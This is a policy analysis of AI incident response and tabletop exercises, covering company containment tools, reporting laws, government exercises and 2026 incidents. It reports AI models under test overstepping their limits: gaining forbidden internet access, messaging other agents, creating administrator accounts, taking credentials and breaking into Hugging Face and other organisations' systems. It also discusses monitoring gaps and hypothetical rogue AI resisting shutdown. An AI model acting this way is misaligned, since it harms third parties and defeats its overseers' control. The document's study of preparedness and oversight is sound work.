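When one of its models does something dangerous, an AI company has to detect the problem, judge how serious it is, put one person in charge (the incident commander), contain the model, keep the evidence, notify those affected, explain itself to the public and get back to normal work. For each step, the table lists what staff can rehearse in a discussion and what they can learn only from a live drill.

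| Step | What a discussion can rehearse | What only a live drill can show |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Who receives an alert, and which behaviour should worry them | Whether the monitoring picks up a planted warning sign |
| Judge severity | Whether a given set of facts is serious enough to stop work | Whether staff spot those facts among hundreds of other alerts |
| Name a commander | Who takes charge, and who stands in for them | Whether that person answers the phone at 03:00 |
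| Contain | Which restriction to choose, and who can order it | Whether it works, how long it takes and whether it reaches every copy |
| Keep evidence | Which records investigators will need, and who holds them | Whether engineers can save the records before a shutdown erases them |
| Notify | Whom to tell, in what order, and how much | Whether the contact details still work |
| Communicate | Writing a public statement against the clock | Very little, since writing the statement is most of the real task |
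| Recover | Who approves a restart, and what they need to see first | Whether the repaired system works and stays secure |

Judging severity probably deserves the most time in a tabletop exercise. People do it mainly by arguing over incomplete facts, which such an exercise reproduces well, and if they get it wrong, nobody takes the later steps.

### The containment toolkit

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out a toolkit for containing a model that people are already using. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they adapted incident response practices from cybersecurity and described five kinds of restriction:

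- **Users.** The company blocks particular people or groups, or lets in only those it has approved.
- **Frequency.** It caps how many requests the model will take in an hour.
- **Capabilities.** It filters dangerous outputs, for example, or limits how far the model can act on its own.
- **Uses.** It bans the model from high-stakes work, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
- **Shutdown.** It takes the model off the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it or, at the extreme, destroys it.

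A company can combine these, and choosing a combination is a good task for a discussion. Two of the invented cases in *Deployment corrections* could serve as scenarios with little change. In the first, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers in areas such as emergency services and energy. In the second, attackers use another firm's leaked model to get past the company's filters. The company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but withdraws it completely after realising that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Both a security specialist and a customer manager need to take part in the exercise, because the first would probably think of the stolen accounts and the second of customers such as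 an ambulance service.

O'Brien and colleagues also want companies to arrange fallback systems for customers and to sign contracts that let the companies impose restrictions. Lawyers can check a contract during a discussion, but a hospital has to try running on the fallback system to find out whether it can.

Shutting down a model gets harder as more customers depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. A company that withdraws a widely used model today could break its customers' products and lose those customers to a competitor. The exercise scenario should include those losses.

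The toolkit works only while the company controls access to the model, so it is of little use once anyone can download the weights. It also assumes the model has already been released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were undergoing internal tests, so there were no customers to block and no product to withdraw. A company also needs internal measures, such as stopping a test, cutting the test's network connection, cancelling passwords and securing the weights. If its exercises cover only released products, its staff may never have discussed who can order these measures.

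### Reporting duties and deadlines

None of the main sets of rules on reporting AI incidents requires a company to hold exercises.

| Rules | Deadline for telling the authorities | Requires exercises? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
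| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | No |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. But according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply by publishing a framework that nobody had ever tried to follow.

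Deadlines make good injects because they force players to decide what to report before they know everything. Deciding whether an incident is reportable at all can be even harder. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the Hugging Face incident was. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and only one of the definition's four categories can apply without actual harm. That category covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought each condition was debatable in this case and that the increased risk was the hardest to establish.

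Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily. The company later asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

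Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until after the investigation a report is supposed to prompt. That is a flaw in the laws, but companies can plan around it. In an exercise, the facilitator could give the lawyers only what a company would know in the first hour and ask whether they would report. If the lawyers spend the whole turn on the definition of deception, the company would probably do better with a simpler rule, such as telling the state whenever a model gets into someone else's systems. The company also needs a separate rule for warning victims, since 15 days is far too long to leave a stolen password in use.

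### What companies disclose about their readiness

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies which parts of an emergency response they have in place. Its survey lists five items:

- a rollback to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, tested in the past year
- restrictions on a model's capabilities, also tested in the past year
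- at least one full live drill or simulation in the past year
- a written plan with a threshold for triggering it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster
- a 24-hour protocol for communicating with government agencies, with named contacts

The Future of Life Institute published answers from three companies in July 2025 and from a different group in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026.

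| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Everything except the live drill | All five items |
| xAI | Rollback and restrictions | Did not return the survey |
| OpenAI | "Other", with an explanation | "Other", with an explanation |
| Anthropic | No answer published | "Other", with links to its policies |
| Google DeepMind | No answer published | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question appears |
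| Meta | No answer published | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question appears |

Z.ai, a Chinese company, is thus the only one to have ticked the live drill in either year. The blanks for Google DeepMind and Meta don't show that they held no drills. Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the form for an earlier round, let companies skip questions, and a company may have reasons to keep its emergency arrangements private. Z.ai's ticks are also weak evidence, since the company did not have to describe its drill. The survey's phrase "drill/simulation" is loose enough that two companies could hold the same event and answer differently. The index gave Z.ai a D- overall, and the company has no published safety framework, although the reviewers credited it with some meaningful incident response arrangements.

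OpenAI's explanation is more informative than a ticked box. The company wrote in both years that it could roll back models worldwide. Both times, its example was an update to GPT-4o, one of its chat models, which it had withdrawn after finding the new version too flattering. A real rollback of a widely used product is better evidence than a drill, but it only shows that OpenAI could replace one version of a product with another. In July 2026, the models causing the trouble were being tested, and bringing back an older version would not have removed the administrator accounts they had created.

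OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. It did not say whether it had rehearsed those plans in its preparedness exercises.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, committed the company to writing procedures for incidents such as the theft of model weights and running exercises on them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. In its survey answer, it pointed to its documents but did not say whether it had held an exercise. Anthropic says the framework it published to comply with SB 53 covers how it responds to safety incidents.

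Google DeepMind discloses less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents there. The 2026 index adds that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. Which body has that power would be a good first question for a tabletop exercise, and the company could answer it quickly.

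### How OpenAI responded in July 2026

OpenAI had several chances to act before its models reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging unauthorised messages with other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical account of the incident, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

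On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They told the software's maker about the weakness the next day, and testing resumed on 7 July. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

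Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. By the time it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found its models' connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, its monitoring raised an alert about agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, by which time the agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they called the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those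 credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

Containment took longer than the announcement might suggest. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and blocked the test from running. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model and related models. On 29 July, they found another saved version from the same family still in use and shut it down too.

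OpenAI notified its board's safety and security committee, Hugging Face, and the maker of the compromised software. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it would also notify the owners of other services where the models had used exposed passwords.

OpenAI's first statement did not satisfy the public. At a media round table on 23 July, the company's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident, saying the investigation was continuing. Fortune (2026) reported that by the next day, executives at AI companies were demanding details and OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The first statement had also called one of the models "pre-release", and a week later OpenAI had to clarify that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. People reading a draft aloud in an exercise could well have caught that ambiguity.

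In August, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI safety incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims or approve a restart. Tabletop exercises are good at testing these decisions, but OpenAI's list of changes to its incident response doesn't include exercises.

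Since then, OpenAI has had real practice at pausing work. In August, it disclosed that it had paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that, before the Hugging Face announcement, the company had paused another model that had left its test environment and posted to GitHub. So by July its staff could stop a model when they thought the situation was serious enough.

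Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI. CrowdStrike checked its key findings, but as an adviser to the company. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent study of the models' behaviour. However, they had agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI investigated the incident or fixed the problems, and their study covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local. That period leaves out the warning in May and the response after 19 July.

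### The three incidents Anthropic found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on Thursday, 23 July. They stopped all cybersecurity testing the same day, after seeing signs that Claude models had reached the internet. By Friday they had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. On Monday, Anthropic told the three organisations and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments the models had used. It published its findings on 30 July.

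Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations when it published, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third. In the most serious case, a model obtained passwords and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The victim, Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |
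| From the break-in to tracing its source | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest incidents |
| From tracing the source to telling the victims | Same day | 3 days, over a weekend |
| From telling the victims to telling the public | 1 day | 3 days |

Anthropic looks slow at detection in the table, but the victims had not detected anything either, so nobody had alerted it. Once it started looking, it found all three incidents within two days. If it had done the same review in May, it could have warned at least some victims more than two months earlier.

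Anthropic has since changed its monitoring and its arrangements with outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. For its internal cybersecurity tests, it now has a system that detects an attempt to leave the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must verify that each environment is isolated before a test begins, tell the model explicitly what it may not touch, and monitor it continuously.

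Anthropic also asks them to let the model try to break out first, under close human supervision and without internet access. This is close to a live drill of the containment step and can reveal a weakness that neither company knows about, but it doesn't rehearse how staff would respond if the model escaped during a real test.

### What a tabletop exercise would probably have exposed

The decision on 27 June is the strongest case for a tabletop exercise. A facilitator could have told OpenAI's on-call staff that agents in a test were using an internal service to pass messages and explore the network, and asked whether they would stop the test. Some players might have answered as the real staff did. But a researcher who studies misaligned models would probably have objected, and the group would have had to work out who would decide. OpenAI later decided to define escalation triggers and decision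 rights, which suggests that its plan had not made clear enough who had the final say.

That scenario is easy to write in hindsight, but in spring 2026 the designers might well have chosen a stolen model or a dangerous chatbot instead. They would not have needed to foresee the message board, though, because any scenario in which a model under test acts outside its task would have raised the same question about who can stop it.

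The warning in late May is a different problem, because the people who saw it were not the ones who later handled the incident. An exercise could have exposed this if the organisers had invited research staff and asked whom they would tell about an agent behaving strangely. An exercise for the security team alone would probably have missed it, because the players would have discussed how to handle a report without noticing that the people most likely to make one did not know they should.

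A tabletop exercise would also have been useful for the restart on 7 July. Players who have just fixed a fault are usually keen to get back to work, so the facilitator could ask what they would need to know first. A fairly obvious answer is why the agents were doing this, and pursuing that question might have led the group to the message board.

At the time of the phone call on 17 July, OpenAI was running tests of autonomous hacking, and Hugging Face had just announced that an autonomous agent had hacked it. A suitable inject would be a news report that an unknown AI agent has attacked another company, followed by the question "Could it be ours, and how would we find out?" If OpenAI's staff had asked this, the two companies might have compared evidence three days sooner, although OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name. Anthropic could have used the same inject, since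 it asked the question about its own models only after OpenAI had shown that an AI company's own model could be responsible.

A discussion exercise might have made Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular worse. Both companies believed that the test environments had no internet access. If a facilitator had asked whether the environments were isolated, both would probably have said yes, and the after-action report would have recorded the isolation as confirmed. A more careful facilitator would have asked who had last checked, and when. That might have revealed that each company was relying on the other, but somebody would still have had to test the connection to find out that it was open.

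A discussion exercise could easily rehearse the weekend between Anthropic's discovery and its warnings to the victims. Anthropic does not explain the gap, and staff may have needed the time to confirm whose systems the models had entered. A facilitator could set the discovery on a Friday afternoon and ask whether anyone is allowed to call a victim before the investigation is complete. Finding a working contact at an unfamiliar company is harder to simulate, and staff would learn more from looking up the security contacts of ten real organisations than from discussing the problem.

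A discussion exercise would have helped least with detection and the final stages of containment. It could have revealed that the automatic review system OpenAI uses in its products was switched off during tests. OpenAI later found that this system would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. But the company could have tested whether the remaining monitoring worked only by planting a warning sign. Players also could not have known about the saved model that turned up on 29 July, because the staff who reported the shutdown on 23 July did not know about it.

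Part of the delay on 19 July probably came from the responders, who needed time to understand the alert and may also have hesitated to stop a test that colleagues were relying on. A company could separate these two causes by giving its on-call staff the real alert from 27 June in a tabletop exercise and recording how long they take to decide. It could then have them actually stop a harmless test run while still timing them.

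## Whether it can rehearse a government's response

Much of a government's response to a crisis takes place in meetings. When a president's senior advisers discuss whether to blame a foreign state for an attack, they argue over an incomplete briefing. This is close to what players do in a tabletop exercise, so the format suits cabinet-level decisions well. But an exercise rehearses a particular government's response only if the players include people who would attend the real meeting or who have done those jobs before. The exercise also leaves out most of what happens after the meeting, when agencies have to carry out the decision.

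### The Robot Insurgency runs

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied greatly between runs, from one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, in the third to 11 current or former officials and no analysts in the fourth. Smith and colleagues often report how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials made different choices from the analysts.

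In turn 1, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, there are disruptions across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. In turn 2, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories.

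The response the players wanted depended on who was responsible. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for a forceful response, including steps to stop China from moving against Taiwan. They wanted a broad coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI system. A government can't easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could prevent the right response in the second.

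Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of essential services and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre could still do harm if a hospital keeps its records there. The players knew that their emergency measures would disrupt the economy, but they had no estimate of how much.

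Players also favoured more aggressive action when they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. This is worrying because real advisers would know least in the first hours. RAND could study the effect by telling only half of the groups that a second attack is unlikely.

All four groups asked whether the government could shut down some machines without shutting down everything, and they doubted it could. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and for essential services they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too general to identify which machines to shut down. The companies that make and run the machines would have to help, and some of those companies are foreign. Some players wanted physical off switches because an attacker could take over a software switch. When two groups worked backwards to consider what the government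 could have done earlier, they worried about the security of such switches and their effect on civil rights. A ministry could learn how hard selective shutdown would be by trying to list every networked delivery robot and self-driving taxi in one city, with a phone number for each operator.

In turn 2 of a single run, every group recommended a response that relied on large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Perhaps the most useful finding was that only one group reportedly pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks this would need. The other groups may have thought of it without saying so, but a real committee could easily fail to raise it too. In a later run, the facilitator could announce at the start of turn 2 that nobody may assume a phone call is secure.

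Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on what people should do. Some players wanted civilians to help, even by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Officials could settle at least part of this disagreement before a crisis, since it doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

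The three European exercises came closer to rehearsals because all the players were senior officials. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the FlowGPT scenario, the players first had to deal with criminals misusing a model their government had backed, and then with an equally capable model that anyone could download.

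Shamir and colleagues, who published the results in July 2026, say that six issues dominated all three sessions, but they list seven. The table matches each issue with the preparation that seems to address it most directly.

| What the players debated | What they wanted to have ready |
|---|---|
| When do AI-enabled cyberattacks become a national crisis? | Escalation thresholds agreed in advance |
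| How should a government act against an AI company it has funded and promoted? | Regular information from developers, with public funding and contracts as leverage |
| How can it manage risks it has no reliable way to measure? | Its own experts to evaluate AI models |
| How can it prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download? | Nothing specific |
| How can it protect critical infrastructure? | Regular reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are |
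| Which allies, or even potential adversaries, should receive threat intelligence? | International arrangements that can take effect quickly |
| How can it use the crisis to improve its institutions? | Nothing specific |

The players also wanted a communications strategy that would give practical information to the people and organisations most at risk. They thought this would be more useful than a general warning or silence. That is plausible, but no members of the public were there to react.

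The players had no threshold, so they lost time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it. A government could fix this fairly easily by deciding, for example, that the cabinet meets if AI-enabled attacks disrupt hospitals in two regions on the same day. Having a threshold matters more than exactly where it is set, and officials can revise it after each exercise.

The conflict over FlowGPT's developer is harder to resolve. The government had given the company money and public support, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. Ministers also depended on the company for information about the model's risks, and the company had reasons to play them down. Germany is now planning an institute that could provide a second opinion. According to LawAI, which does legal research on AI, the institute's scope is not yet clear. The decision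 to create it seems to refer mainly to the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity.

The players found no comparable answer to the downloadable model, although the designers had built turn 2 around it. International agreements might help keep the next such model from spreading, but they can't recall copies that criminals already have. By then a government can do little except protect the likely targets, so a follow-up exercise should probably include people who run hospitals and power grids.

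In the scenario, FlowGPT's developer depended on the three governments' support. They might not have that advantage in a real crisis, because many of the most capable models come from American companies. A European cabinet facing misuse of an American model would have to persuade the company or contact the US government, and the exercise did not include either conversation.

### Viral Uplift and the Canadian workshop

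In RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players included senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. Shenk and colleagues report that the players asked for better disease surveillance, ways to monitor who was acquiring such weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

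The players had to decide whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them. Restricting models would also affect well-intentioned scientists and companies, so players had to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. They also debated the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. That debate is especially difficult when a release is accidental, because a threat of retaliation can't deter an accident, though it might deter a state from building the weapon.

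The Canadian event was a different kind of exercise. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 people to Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They discussed five scenarios for 2030. In the first, AI progress has stalled. In the second, AI is advanced but still falls short of human ability in some ways. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In one of these, rival companies or states each control a superintelligence. In another, a single company or state controls the only one. In the last, nobody controls it.

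The workshop could not rehearse a response because nobody played a minister or had to choose an action before the next turn. It did bring out assumptions that could affect a government's response. Some participants who discussed a superintelligence under China's sole control called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. They worried less about American control because the United States was an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some participants replied that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side. That answer would be a good starting point for a real exercise because it doesn't include any action for the Canadian government to take.

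The group that discussed an uncontrolled superintelligence expected events to move much faster than officials could make decisions. It considered using electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronic equipment worldwide, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. Its more practical suggestions included isolated computer networks, stockpiles and backup systems that work without computers. The group that discussed a stall in AI progress concluded that wider use of existing models would still transform national security. Officials who doubt that superintelligence is coming therefore also have reason to prepare.

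The workshop only weakly supports its headline recommendation that governments prepare for superintelligence within five years. Participants received a background paper beforehand that set out the scenarios, and *AI National Security Scenarios* draws its main messages from the literature as well as the discussion. The organisers may be right, but the participants did not arrive at the idea independently.

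### Which gaps recur

The table compares what participants in the four sets of exercises said their governments needed. A dash means the published findings do not list the point.

| Need | Robot Insurgency | Germany, Netherlands, France | Viral Uplift | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the technical facts | Rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI systems | Evaluation that doesn't rely on the developer | Monitoring of who is acquiring AI-enabled weapons | International monitoring of AI capabilities |
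| Knowing when to act | – | Thresholds for a national crisis | Thresholds for escalation and deterrence | Milestones linked to planned responses |
| Working with companies | Joint shutdowns and help from AI laboratories | Regular information from developers | – | Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| Working with other states | A back channel to China and plans for rapid diplomacy | Arrangements that take effect quickly | – | Agreements prepared before a crisis |
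| Protecting essential services | Backups for finance, food and health care | Reviews of weak points | Early warning of outbreaks | Isolated networks and backups that work without computers |

The need to judge technical facts appears in every column, though in Viral Uplift doing so is closer to ordinary intelligence work. This need was also a leading concern in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. A government that can examine a model quickly would be better prepared for a theft, an accident or a rival's announcement.

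These exercises are less independent than they appear in the table. RAND designed all of them except the Canadian workshop and used the same two-turn format for each. Some researchers worked on both American scenarios. If RAND's designers tend to write scenarios in which officials lack technical information, players in any country will ask for more of it. The Canadian workshop is better evidence because other people designed it, even though its participants discussed a much more distant future.

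Other needs clearly come from the scenario. Players asked about switches for robots because robots had killed people, and about disease surveillance because there was a pandemic. A minister who had only played the European exercise might never think about either. Surveillance would still matter far more than an agreement with an AI company if an engineered virus appeared, but the case for spending money on it depends on how likely a pandemic is, which an exercise can't show.

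*AI National Security Scenarios* divides preparations in a similar way. "No regrets" policies, such as monitoring AI incidents, would help in most futures. "Necessary bets", such as an emergency plan for disabling a rogue superintelligence, would help in only one. Governments usually start with the first group and keep the second in reserve. The Canadian organisers recommend starting on both, because some bets would take too long to prepare once they became necessary. That seems right for cheap preparations such as drafting an emergency law, but it is a weak argument for expensive ones, since almost any project could qualify as a bet on some future.

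### Whether there was a plan to test

None of the four sets of exercises tested an existing national plan. The draft playbook that CISA tested in 2024 mainly covered information sharing, a small part of a national response. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one. Their comments are evidence that no plan existed, but not proof, since two-thirds of the players were analysts, and even a serving official may not know of another department's secret plans. A ministry could find out in an afternoon whether a plan exists by asking each department to bring whatever it would use on the first day of an incident.

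A year before RAND ran its exercises, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government might detect and respond to a loss of control, the theft of a model by a foreign actor, and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. It noted that the government's National Preparedness Report omitted AI risks. It recommended a formal plan for each kind of emergency, triggers for activating it, regular drills, a dedicated emergency unit, and a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency. RAND's players asked for many similar things, so the exercises partly confirmed needs that desk research had identified at much lower cost.

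Somani and colleagues found in July 2025 that governments and other organisations had no common way to analyse a loss of control and did not agree on the best warning signs. Detection relied mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited checks by outsiders. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also wanted developers to write clear escalation procedures and hold regular training exercises on them.

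Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the creators of Intelligence Rising, has since proposed something closer to a plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Hugging Face break-in probably would not qualify. The framework sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The last column of the table suggests a question for an exercise.

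| Class | What the government or company may do | Question for an exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate or stop systems within a single facility | When must the company tell the government? |
| 1 | Cut off parts of the internet, or shut down groups of data centres | Who can order this, and for how long? |
| 2 | Shut down power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | What evidence would justify causing a catastrophe to prevent a worse one? |

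Gruetzemacher also recommends different methods for accidents and adversaries. In an accident, thousands of trading agents from different companies might react to one another and drain a market of cash. Because none of them is trying to escape, an automatic "circuit-breaker" can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash, and people can reset it quickly. An AI system that is resisting control may adapt to whatever people do, so officials would take increasingly severe steps, each approved at a higher level, and keep every step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

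This distinction is useful, but the Robot Insurgency players could not have applied it in turn 1 because they did not know whether they faced a state, terrorists or an AI system. They asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, and acknowledges that officials may not quickly gain the confidence they need for Class 2 measures. An exercise could explore this by giving ministers evidence that fits both an accident and an attack, then asking which measures they would take for the next six hours.

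The framework also covers the stage after containment, which RAND's two turns leave out. Containing a hostile AI system does not destroy it. If it has hidden copies on people's devices, officials who reconnect the network too soon may have to contain it again. But every day without a network harms the public, so officials would face intense pressure to reconnect. RAND could add a third turn, set a month later, in which players decide what to switch back on.

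China has gone further in writing AI into its national emergency plans. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe a four-phase system that the country already uses for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks:

- **Prevention and preparedness.** Authorities and companies reduce risks and write response procedures.
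- **Monitoring and early warning.** They look for signs of an emergency.
- **Response and rescue.** They contain it and limit the harm.
- **Recovery and reconstruction.** They repair the damage and correct their procedures.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. An exercise can test whether agencies assign such levels consistently. The facilitator describes an incident, each agency writes down a level, and the group compares answers.

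China has a framework, but Zhang and colleagues consider its measures for preventing a catastrophe underdeveloped, and say that current rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. As part of the recovery phase, they recommend regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Such exercises would need fewer invented assumptions than RAND's, but would prepare officials less well for an unprecedented crisis.

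Chinese regulators also had some real practice in early 2026, when companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. This was a fairly easy case, because the state could give orders to those organisations and the software was not acting to stay in use.

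### The withdrawal order of June 2026

A few months later, on 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI models. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

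Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power, an export control directive, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This was the first major use of American export controls on AI models rather than chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded that it would have to disable both models for every customer to comply, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported.

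The government cited national security. The order followed an alleged jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined a demonstration and found only minor weaknesses, which it said other available AI systems shared. On 26 June, Anthropic announced that the government would let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day.

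The order showed that the government had a way to get an AI system switched off quickly, which was one of the Robot Insurgency players' questions. But it worked because Anthropic obeyed it and controlled the computers the models ran on. It would not have stopped an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, or the downloadable model in turn 2 of the European exercises.

The order also showed why players worried about selective shutdown. It restricted foreigners but led to a shutdown for everyone, including American customers who may have been using the models to find and fix security flaws. Officials may have expected this, or even wanted it. If they did not, they could have learned of the risk within minutes in a tabletop exercise with a company lawyer, once the facilitator asked how the company knows which users are foreign.

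Judging the risk took much longer than stopping the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Eighteen days passed between the order and its withdrawal, even though the company was cooperating. In Robot Insurgency, the agents had spread around the world after seven days. The need for rapid technical analysis could have been a product of RAND's scripts, but it also appeared in this real case.

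European players had wanted regular information from developers, and in June the US government obtained some by applying pressure. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity in return for the government lifting its export controls, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Agreeing to such terms before a crisis would have been less disruptive, though a company with nothing at stake might have conceded less.

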